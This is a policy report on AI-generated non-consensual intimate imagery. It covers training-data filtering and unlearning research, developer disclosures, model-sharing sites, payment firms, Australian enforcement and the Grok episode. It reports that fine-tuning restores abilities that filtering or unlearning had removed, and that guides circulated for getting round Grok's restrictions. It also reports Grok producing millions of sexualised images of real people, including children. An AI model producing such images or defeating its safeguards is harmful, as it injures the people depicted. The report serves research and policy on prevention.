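Two of the totals are minimums because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. An image that matches several of the words may also be counted more than once. Neither problem could explain the gap between 128 and 179,345.

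Part of the gap, however, is due to version 2.x being unpopular in general. Between versions 1.x and 2.x, the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200, and the number of other models fell by a factor of about 80. The proportion of models that were sexual fell from about a third to a sixth, a much smaller change than the search hits suggest.

The general unpopularity of Stable Diffusion 2.0 could itself be a result of the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who said that the community had abandoned the model because it could not produce sexual content. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, so users had to work harder to generate a person at all. Within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter that still excluded adult content.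 A badly calibrated filter can therefore make a model worse for lawful users, and some of those who left may have wanted to make portraits rather than sexual content.

Stability AI made other changes besides filtering. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a higher resolution and a new text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers the image network can use. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained that cleaning the data had reduced sexual content, while the new encoding had made it harder to imitate celebrities and named artists. The encoding change matters for NCII because an intimate deepfake needs a recognisable person as well as a naked body. Some of the protection in version 2.0 may therefore have come from a design decision unconnected with safety.

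Sexual use rose again with SDXL, and a rise after a fall is harder to attribute to chance than a fall alone. But the rise is not independent evidence that training data caused it. Stability AI did not say what was in SDXL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had gone back to including sexual material, partly from users' complaints about version 2.0 and partly from the rise itself. SDXL was also a better model and would have drawn users of all kinds.

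The comparison is even weaker evidence about the total amount of harm. Anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using 1.x, which Stability AI could not recall, and many did. The Decoder reported that Mostaque told critics they could fine-tune sexual content back into the new version. The number of people depicted may therefore not have fallen, even though the number of sexual models dropped from tens of thousands to 186 for one release. The episode does show that people who want sexual content prefer a model that can produce it without extra work. Showing that filtering reduces abuse overall would require a period in which every capable open model was trained on filtered data, and there has been none since August 2022.

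### How long built-in safeguards last

Filtering would still be worthwhile if it made misuse slow enough to deter people. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) defines security in terms of time. An abuser may spend time *t₁* adapting the model, and then needs *Q* attempts that each take time *t₂*. The model is secure against that person if *t₁* + *t₂* × *Q* exceeds some very long period, such as 20 years. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

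If a filter reduced *r* from 20 per cent to 2 per cent (invented numbers), an abuser who wanted a 90 per cent chance of success would need 114 attempts instead of 11. The operator of a hosted service may notice that many attempts, but on a private computer they only take a little more time. The protection for an open-weight model therefore has to come from *t₁*, and Creţu and colleagues argue that adapting the model should take about as much effort as training a new one.

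Current filtering falls far short of that. The researchers trained image models from scratch on data from which they had tried to remove every picture of a child. Filtering out CSAM alone would not be enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult pornography may be able to combine them. Mostaque gave a similar reason for the filter in version 2.0, saying that Stability AI had to exclude either children or pornography. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested whether the filtered models could produce a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses.

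The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 per cent of the children, which would leave millions of images in a dataset of billions. Filtered models produced the substitute image within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Modest fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difference, and fine-tuning worked even when the filtering had been perfect. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and young women. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children from the data gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none.

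This seems to contradict the experiment on biological hazards, in which filtering gave a language model lasting protection. Casper and colleagues suggest an explanation. Current studies indicate that filtering works well for whole fields of science or engineering, which take a long time to learn, and poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language. A video model that already knows human bodies, skin and movement probably has little left to learn before it can depict nudity. If so, sexual content is more like toxic language, and lawmakers should not expect the biology results to carry over.

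Kamachee and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can restore the ability. They disagree with Creţu and colleagues mostly about whether an obstacle that stops only unskilled people counts as protection.

Wan is a poor test of either view. Alibaba wrote in its technical report that it had scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material, but it gave no further details and did not answer Kamachee and colleagues' questions. In the nudity test in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), the unaltered Wan2.2-5B model had a generation rate of 67.3 per cent, so the released model could still depict nudity without retraining. Alibaba's filtering might have satisfied a law that required developers to "filter" their data without saying how well.

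Most current unlearning methods, which try to suppress an ability after training, are fragile too. Kamachee and colleagues cite studies in which carefully chosen prompts or brief further training partly restored the suppressed content. They also cite newer methods designed to survive retraining, including one from 2025 by Abdalla and colleagues that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and still allowed the model to learn harmless ones. Most of this research concerns image models.

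Work on video is catching up, though suppressing an ability can reduce quality. Kamachee and colleagues write that existing methods do not significantly affect a model's other abilities. But *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* reports that applying the T2VUnlearning method to the video model CogVideoX-2B lowered a measure of image quality from 0.55 to 0.39, while the average score for the appearance of ten ordinary objects, such as churches and golf balls, fell from 56.2 to 7.4. *CleanVideo* (2026) presents a more selective technique that its developers say erases the target and preserves quality. Developers of open-weight models also need to know how well such a method works after the model is retrained.

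### What the developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten video model families for any mention of filtering, unlearning or tamper resistance, tests for sexual content, and staged release. In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own servers, watches how people use it and corrects problems before publishing the weights. The researchers also wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, about CogVideoX.

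| Model family | Filtering of sexual training data | Tests for sexual content | Licence terms on NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | None reported | None |
| Stable Video Diffusion | None reported | None reported | Two sections prohibit it |
| HunyuanVideo | None reported | None reported | One bullet point |
| LTX-Video | None reported | None reported | None |
| SeedVR2 | None reported | None reported | None |
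| CogVideoX | Unspecified filtering, confirmed by email | Unspecified tests, confirmed by email | None |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | None reported | None reported | Two bullet points |
| Stable Virtual Camera | None reported | None reported | Two sections prohibit it |
| Cosmos | None reported | Red-teaming for sexual content and CSAM | One sentence |
| Mochi 1 | None reported | None reported | None |

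No developer reported unlearning, tamper-resistant training or a staged release, and none had tested its model after harmful fine-tuning. Licence terms, which are unenforceable for open weights, were the most common measure. The review covered only English-language reports, and some developers may have published more in other languages or taken measures they did not report.

Developers that disclosed more about their safeguards did not consistently see less abuse of their models. The developers of Mochi 1 reported nothing, yet its share of sexual content on Reddit and in the model listings was about a twentieth of its share of ordinary content. Alibaba reported filtering, and its model is the most abused. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that reporting was too sparse for them to link particular safeguards to outcomes. A duty to disclose safeguards and test results would therefore have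 some value even if no one yet knows which safeguards to require. Kamachee and colleagues add that companies that volunteer this information attract more criticism than those that don't, so voluntary reporting will probably remain sparse.

Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the open-weight FLUX image models, reported that measures taken after training had reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent before release. It also reported that outside evaluators had found less than a tenth as many serious vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models as in other leading open-weight image models. A commercial developer can therefore run such tests and still publish its weights. *LTX-2* (2026), the technical report on LTX-Video's successor, states in its passage on social impact that responsible use requires people to disclose that a clip is synthetic and to follow content guidelines, which are obligations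 for users only.

### When unfiltered models are already available

The main objection to all of this is that one careful developer cannot change much while Wan and Stable Video Diffusion remain available, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply, as Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues do, that small obstacles still deter unskilled people. They compare this to online piracy, where a review of the evidence concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They also argue that early releases set expectations for later developers, and that a company that excuses itself by pointing to careless competitors gives everyone else the same excuse.

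The comparison with piracy is imperfect because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone who cannot make an intimate deepfake has no lawful substitute and may either give up or look harder. Looking harder may mean asking someone with the skill. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, the people who requested images generally lacked the skill to make them, and a small group of active producers made them on request, the most prolific producing 780 items. Obstacles that would stop most of the forum's users do not protect the victim if these producers can still get past them. The reply is more persuasive for the schoolboy acting on impulse, who may not know where to find such a group.

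Kamachee and colleagues also point out that early decisions have lasting effects. People still use models trained on the original LAION dataset, which contained CSAM, years after a cleaned version appeared. This supports taking precautions before the first release of a powerful model, since later precautions achieve less.

*The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) described a shift towards closed models at Alibaba, but withholding new weights did not end the abuse of its Wan models, whose earlier weights people already had. Atlas Cloud (2026), which sells access to AI models, checked Alibaba's official pages on 20 August 2026 and found no Wan weights newer than version 2.2, from July 2025. Versions 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 were all closed. Yet two-thirds of the videos that Cui and colleagues collected in early 2026, months after the last open release, were still made with Wan. Their detector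 did not separate Wan versions, so some clips may have come from hosted ones.

Users move to better models over time, which gives new developers some influence. If the strongest open models of the next few years resisted sexual misuse, abusers would have to use older, less realistic models or do more work. This depends on nearly all the leading open developers taking similar care. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the H3 video model, limited the regions covered by its open-weight licence while offering access through its own servers worldwide. It said it could enforce safeguards, including protection against misuse involving minors, on its own servers but not once the weights had been released. MiniMax described the limit as temporary. A regional licence also does not stop anyone from copying the weights.

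Sand.ai's planned release of MAGI-2 may be the next important case. According to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model has 480 billion parameters, about four times as many as the preview version from August. Few home computers could run a model that large, so if the release goes ahead, most people who want to use it will probably need an operator to run it for them. Operators would then be able to check users' requests again.

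## Model-sharing sites, payment firms and hosts

Operators that never check their users' requests still rely on suppliers, some of which are very large companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites the news site Indicator's audit of 85 nudifier websites. Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

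### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai hosts fine-tuned models and sells its users a currency, Buzz, to spend on generating images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable model variants meant to depict identifiable people, all based on two families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Civitai hosted the overwhelming majority of them.

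Civitai's suppliers had objected to some of its content before. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that the cloud company OctoML stopped working with Civitai in December 2023, days after the technology news outlet 404 Media reported that users were making sexual images of children. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that after payment firms demanded changes in spring 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find.

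404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor despite these concessions and paused card payments from 23 May 2025, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships. In the same month, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. The company attributed the ban partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Payment firms probably mattered more, since as late as July neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making intimate deepfakes, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. That month Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment firms.

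### Where the deleted models went

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change. Users had already organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. By July 2025 they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the files generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate index of the people depicted. 404 Media traced the copies using a list from the Zurich researchers that included each deleted file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. An identical copy has the same hash whatever its name, so Hugging Face could probably have found these files in a similar way.

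As far as anyone had established, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face, where casual users had more trouble finding them. But the archivists may well have saved the most popular models first, in which case that tenth would account for much more than a tenth of the use.

Hugging Face was slow to respond, and the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, then sent the company links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them but had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report it. Those rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but they did not expressly prohibit models of real people, which produce sexual images only when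 prompted to. Not all the sexual models on the site moved there because of Civitai's ban. One, of a young-looking actress, had been there for almost five months, since before the ban.

Newer video models also make such a ban less useful, because an image-to-video model can start from a photograph of a person and needs no separate model of their likeness. Civitai's ban left general sexual models in place, and Kamachee and colleagues still found sexual videos made with Wan and other open models on the site later that year. The ban therefore probably helped celebrities, the subjects of most likeness models, more than private people with photographs online.

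### Australia's duties for services and sharing sites

Australia has placed legal duties on model-sharing sites, whereas Civitai faced mainly commercial pressure. The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, set these duties in its *Designated Internet Services* industry standard (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The standard applies to services based anywhere, so far as they serve people in Australia. It covers child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material, and certain depictions of crime, violence and drugs, but has no separate category for intimate deepfakes of adults.

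The standard defines a *high impact generative AI* service as one that lets people produce material with a machine learning model and can generate pornography or material so extreme that Australia refuses to classify it. A service falls outside this category if its controls make the risk of such use immaterial, which gives general video services a reason to install good filters. The standard defines a *model distribution platform* as a service that lets users upload models and whose purposes include making models available. A developer that publishes only its own model on its own site would not meet this definition.

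| Duty concerning child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material | Generative AI service | Model distribution platform |
|---|---|---|
| Deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for it | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent outputs that contain it | Yes | No |
| Test models regularly and correct them | Yes | No |
| Detect child abuse material automatically in training data, prompts and outputs | Yes | No |
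| Make AI outputs distinguishable, for example with provenance data | Yes | No |
| Require uploaders to minimise the risk that their models will generate it | No | Yes |
| Act on learning of misuse | Remove the material and stop further generation | The same, and act on the model, for example by limiting access |

The operator of a nudifier built on someone else's model may be unable to change that model. The standard allows for this, but the operator must then use whatever other measures are available, such as checking prompts and finished images. A platform must enforce its terms when it learns of a breach, and must produce evidence of what it did if the matter reaches court. A platform that lets visitors run models on its site is still exempt from the stricter duties on generative services, which is a considerable gap. The maximum penalty under Australia's Online Safety Act is A$49.5 million.

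Some companies dispute whether the rules apply to them. In a letter published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), the code-sharing site GitHub argued that it was not a model distribution platform because it blocks ordinary uploads larger than 100 mebibytes and few people use its separate feature for larger files. But the definition requires only that making models available be *a* purpose of the service. Ding and colleagues also record that GitHub hosted several early tools for making sexual deepfakes.

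### What enforcement achieved in Australia

On 2 September 2025 eSafety formally warned a UK-based company whose nudifier services were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) found that the company had no effective way to deter or prevent the generation of child sexual exploitation material, and could not automatically detect abuse images in its services' output. It also had not given users the required information about the regulator. In November eSafety announced that the company had withdrawn three services from Australia.

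The services later returned under a new owner, with age checks. By then eSafety also had industry codes, in force since March 2026, requiring services that can generate pornography to keep children out. According to eSafety (2026), an Argentina-based nudifier ignored the regulator's first approaches. On 19 May eSafety directed the service to comply within 14 days, and the service closed to Australians along with two associated ones. A third company received a direction on 16 June and promised to comply. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* states that the seven nudifiers most used in the country had by then left or taken measures to comply.

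This is a better result than sceptics of regulating apps would predict, since eSafety obtained it from foreign companies without publicly naming them or going to court. But the rules eSafety used protect children, either as the people depicted or as users, so an adult who passes an age check may still be able to make a nude image of a colleague. The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it would legislate to ban nudifiers, and eSafety still described this as an intention in mid-2026.

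eSafety handled Hugging Face without a formal warning. It told the company that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. In November 2025 Hugging Face changed its terms to require all account holders to minimise the risk that models they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists no action against a model-sharing site between then and November 2026.

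Hugging Face still hosted tools that made fake nudes of adults under the new terms. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) records a July 2026 finding by the research group AI Forensics that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without any attempt to get round a safeguard. Hugging Face may not have broken the Australian standard by hosting them, because the terms that the standard requires do not cover nude images of adults.

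### The map of supporting technologies

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, journalism, laws and company policies, to identify eleven kinds of technology behind AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Three are used to create images: training datasets, models, and the apps or websites through which people use models. Distribution channels, such as social platforms and dedicated sites, spread the images. People find the tools and images through deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores. Developer platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, cloud hosts and similar service providers supply infrastructure, and payment processors let sellers make money.

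Most laws do not address model-sharing sites, payment firms or hosts. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 US states and found that only five explicitly target technology companies, while most of the others concern individuals who make, request or share images. They compare prevention to whack-a-mole, because when authorities or companies remove one image, model or app, another soon replaces it. For example, Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, and many members moved to a dedicated site that eventually had more than 650,000 users. That site closed in May 2025 after an unidentified service provider permanently stopped serving it.

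The closure supports their view that suppliers can be more effective targets than individual images, but it is less clear what the site's users did next. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, cites research by Open Measures showing that daily activity on an anonymous forum's request board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May 2026. Some users may have moved there from the closed site, but such growth would also be likely if the tools had become better and more popular.

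Ding and colleagues do not measure how much abuse moves elsewhere when one part of the system closes. They suggest studying Civitai's ban to find out, for instance by tracking whether it reduced the number of sexual models or of nudifiers in app stores. They also know of no study linking nudifiers to particular models, because the apps do not disclose which models they use. Without such a study, nobody can say how many apps a sharing site would disable by deleting a given model.

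### Members of the European Parliament

Search engines can also limit access to this material, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation has tested how they use this power. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They ran the searches through Google's programming interface between 26 and 30 September, without downloading images or contacting the sites. They found results for 50 MEPs. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

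| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery that was online at the time | 8 |
| A page about the MEP with a link to a nudifier | 22 |
| Another findable page or request that named the MEP | 11 |
| A search record that no longer led to such content | 37 |
| A search record from a website that authorities had removed | 26 |

An MEP can appear in several rows. The headline figure covers more people than the eight MEPs with imagery online, who were all women and made up about 3 per cent of the Parliament's female members. Some of the old records may never have led to an image, because websites use politicians' names to attract visitors from search engines. But the method misses private chats, websites outside the list and pages that Google has not indexed. The total is also uncertain. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier'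 apps* (2026) reports that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, put the number of affected members at 60.

Shultz had used a similar method for 5,872 members of national parliaments, and found exposure for one in 14 women and one in 500 men. As a check, he searched for 100 invented names. Seven happened to match real adult performers, and the others returned nothing. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws against deepfakes, which Shultz attributes to weak enforcement.

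The two audits also show how much removal depends on firms acting together. Shortly before Shultz published, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 national politicians. But in late September, Google still returned results for ten MEPs from recently seized New York domains, and for ten MEPs from another site that authorities had seized nearly four months earlier.

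Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove all results for a domain automatically once authorities have seized it. They also want due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars, which would have to look for abusive customers rather than wait for complaints. They would put these duties in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, and add "failure to prevent" liability modelled on British offences for bribery and fraud. Under those offences, a company can be guilty if someone acting on its behalf commits the crime, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to stop it. Extending this liability to hosts and payment firms would be a large step, because a nudifier is their customer and does not act on their behalf.

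### Private censorship and displacement

Payment firms already decide what many websites can show, but their rules have not depended on consent. The rules they imposed on Civitai in spring 2025 covered fictional fetish content as well as real people. Civitai later banned likenesses of real people "in any context", which excludes both satire of politicians and sexual images of actresses. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe refused to serve lawful adult businesses while processing payments for sites that people used to make sexual images of others without consent.

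Model-sharing sites can be arbitrary too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had taken down models that made China's president sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Public officials sometimes add to the pressure without passing a law. In 2025, according to Ding and colleagues, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others, asking them to identify and drop sellers of deepfake tools. A site that loses its payment service after such a letter may have no official decision to appeal.

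A legal duty could improve on this if it covered only tools for making intimate images without consent and gave affected businesses a right of appeal. It could also make firms too cautious. A payment processor earns little from a small site for lawful erotic art and might face prosecution if it misjudges a nudifier, so dropping both would be the safe choice. The risk to lawful material is greatest when hosts and registrars act, because they often can act only against a whole website, while a model-sharing site can delete a single file. It therefore makes sense to place the first duty on sharing sites and app stores, and to turn to hosts and registrars when a site exists for abuse or refuses to act.

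The risk that services and models will move elsewhere is a weaker objection to these measures than it seems. The Australian nudifiers returned with age checks, and most of Civitai's deleted models were not on Hugging Face when reporters looked. But pressure through payment firms works only on services that need the money. It does not affect people who share models for free, and some sellers accept cryptocurrency.

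App stores are easier to test because they choose which apps to list. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that on 2 December the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps spreading on their platforms.

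## Grok: one company as developer, app and platform

Nudifiers, model-sharing sites and payment firms are usually separate businesses, so an authority must first work out which of them can stop the abuse and which the law covers. Grok's case looked simpler. Elon Musk's company xAI trained the model behind the chatbot, ran its app and website, and owned X, the social platform where Grok posted its images. Over about eleven days around New Year 2026, people used Grok to make millions of sexualised images, including images of women who had only posted ordinary photographs of themselves. xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

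### How the editing feature worked

Grok has a public account on X. Users could ask the account to alter someone's photograph, and it posted the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), describes requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses. Unlike most nudifiers, Grok was free. It typically refused to produce nudity but agreed to show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

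The feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. On 5 January a woman who found a sexualised picture of herself told the account to delete it immediately and said she had not given permission. The next day X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

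### Four counts of the images

Four groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The last column shows an average over the whole period. For the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, that average is calculated from their totals.

| Who counted | Period | Method | What they counted | Result | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Sample of 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | About half of the sample | Not estimated |
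| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Analysis of one day's posts from Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 160,000 in the day | 6,700 |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; reporters checked a selection | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 random images, scaled up to 4.6 million | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million | 11,400 |

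The counts probably differ largely because of their definitions. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the New York Times counted only women and chose a conservative estimate. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed the case, so it helps that the Times, using its own method, also arrived at a figure in the millions. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published Oh's count. TechSpot adds that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined.

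These figures do not measure NCII. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, so its total may include images of invented people and of users who, like Musk, wanted a picture of themselves. But all four counts cover only what Grok's account posted on X, and leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, where the results could be far more explicit.

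According to The Decoder, CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about age could move it further. In its first report, AI Forensics (2026) found that 2 per cent of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. An AI model judged the ages, and the 2 per cent included images that were not sexual.

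### What the company changed

On 8 January (9 January according to Holyrood), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. That block applied worldwide, but a second block, on newly generated pictures of the same kind, applied only where they were illegal.

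The measures on X worked fairly well. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Some of the fall may be due to casual users leaving when the feature stopped being free. Still, the company could evidently reduce the problem within days once it chose to, as predicted by the economic argument for making the operator of a hosted model responsible. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

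These restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. On X, 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH had identified were still public on 15 January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official on Grok's website. By then, people were openly sharing guides to getting round the restrictions.

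xAI had devoted few people to safety. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year. SpaceXSI maintains that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

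### Legal responses by role

Authorities and victims turned to several kinds of law. Each kind treats the Musk companies in a different role.

| Role that the law addresses | Who acted | Against whom | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social platform | European Commission | X | Investigation opened 26 January; still undecided on 3 December |
| Social platform | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | X | Investigation opened 12 January; narrowed by October, with no provisional finding |
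| Social platform | Indian government | X | Formal notice demanding action |
| User of personal data | Irish Data Protection Commission | X | Inquiry opened 17 February |
| User of personal data | UK Information Commissioner's Office | X and xAI | Investigations opened 3 February |
| Business selling to consumers | Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and related companies | Lawsuits filed 23 November |
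| Criminal suspect | Paris prosecutor | X | Search of X's French offices, 3 February |
| Maker of a harmful tool | People who say Grok made nude images from their childhood photographs | Grok's operators | Lawsuits under way in November |
| Person who made the image | xAI | Individual users | At least three federal lawsuits by November |
| Service available in the country | Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok | Temporary blocks |

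The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) covers, among other issues, whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions and sent the Commission a special report before doing so. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. X had also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

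X's silence raises the question of whether Grok is part of X. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the two and found three variants of Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. If the European Commission accepted a narrower reading, a platform could escape this duty by placing a risky feature in a sister company. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved an X plan to reverse DSA violations, but the plan appears to concern a separate case.

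The UK's Online Safety Act shows that it matters which layer a law regulates, even when one group owns the model, the app and the platform. The Act mainly covers search services and services on which users share content with each other. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate X over images posted there, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act's duties on illegal content could therefore apply to an image that Grok posted on X, but not to the same image made by a user in a private chat with Grok.

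By 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had discovered that some pornography on X remained accessible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults. X fixed the fault immediately, and it was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

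**Data protection.** A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether a model, an app or a platform handles it, so regulators enforcing data protection law do not have to choose between them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has opened cases against both X and xAI, covering both the development and deployment of Grok. It is examining design choices and the model's safeguards. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

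Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), X's lead data protection regulator in the EU, opened an inquiry into X alone. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built data protection into the design and carried out the required impact assessment. Both inquiries concern the misuse of real people's data, so they would do little about sexual content that shows no real person.

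**Consumer and criminal law.** Virginia and Oregon sued about ten months after the images appeared. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes two main claims in Virginia's suit, one of which concerns design. Attorney General Jay Jones argues that most major developers prevent their products from making sexualised images, while xAI left out such safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode". He cites an instruction to "assume good intent" in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model.

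Jones's other claim is that X misled the public in January by announcing restrictions while people could still make the same images through the app and website. This may be easier to prove, because the court can compare X's statements with what the service still did, without deciding how safe an image generator must be. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of profits. The size of any penalty will depend on what the court counts as a violation. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also proposed the surrender of profits as a remedy for unsafe generators, but they based it on product liability.

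French prosecutors went further and opened a criminal investigation. Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe* reports that they searched X's offices while investigating suspected unlawful data extraction and complicity in possessing child pornography. Users can also be prosecuted. In the UK, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent became an offence on 6 February, after most of the Grok images had appeared.

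*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs hold the chatbot directly responsible for nude images based on photographs of them as children. Vergnolle mentions further allegations, as yet unproven, that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and omitted standard safeguards. SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic.

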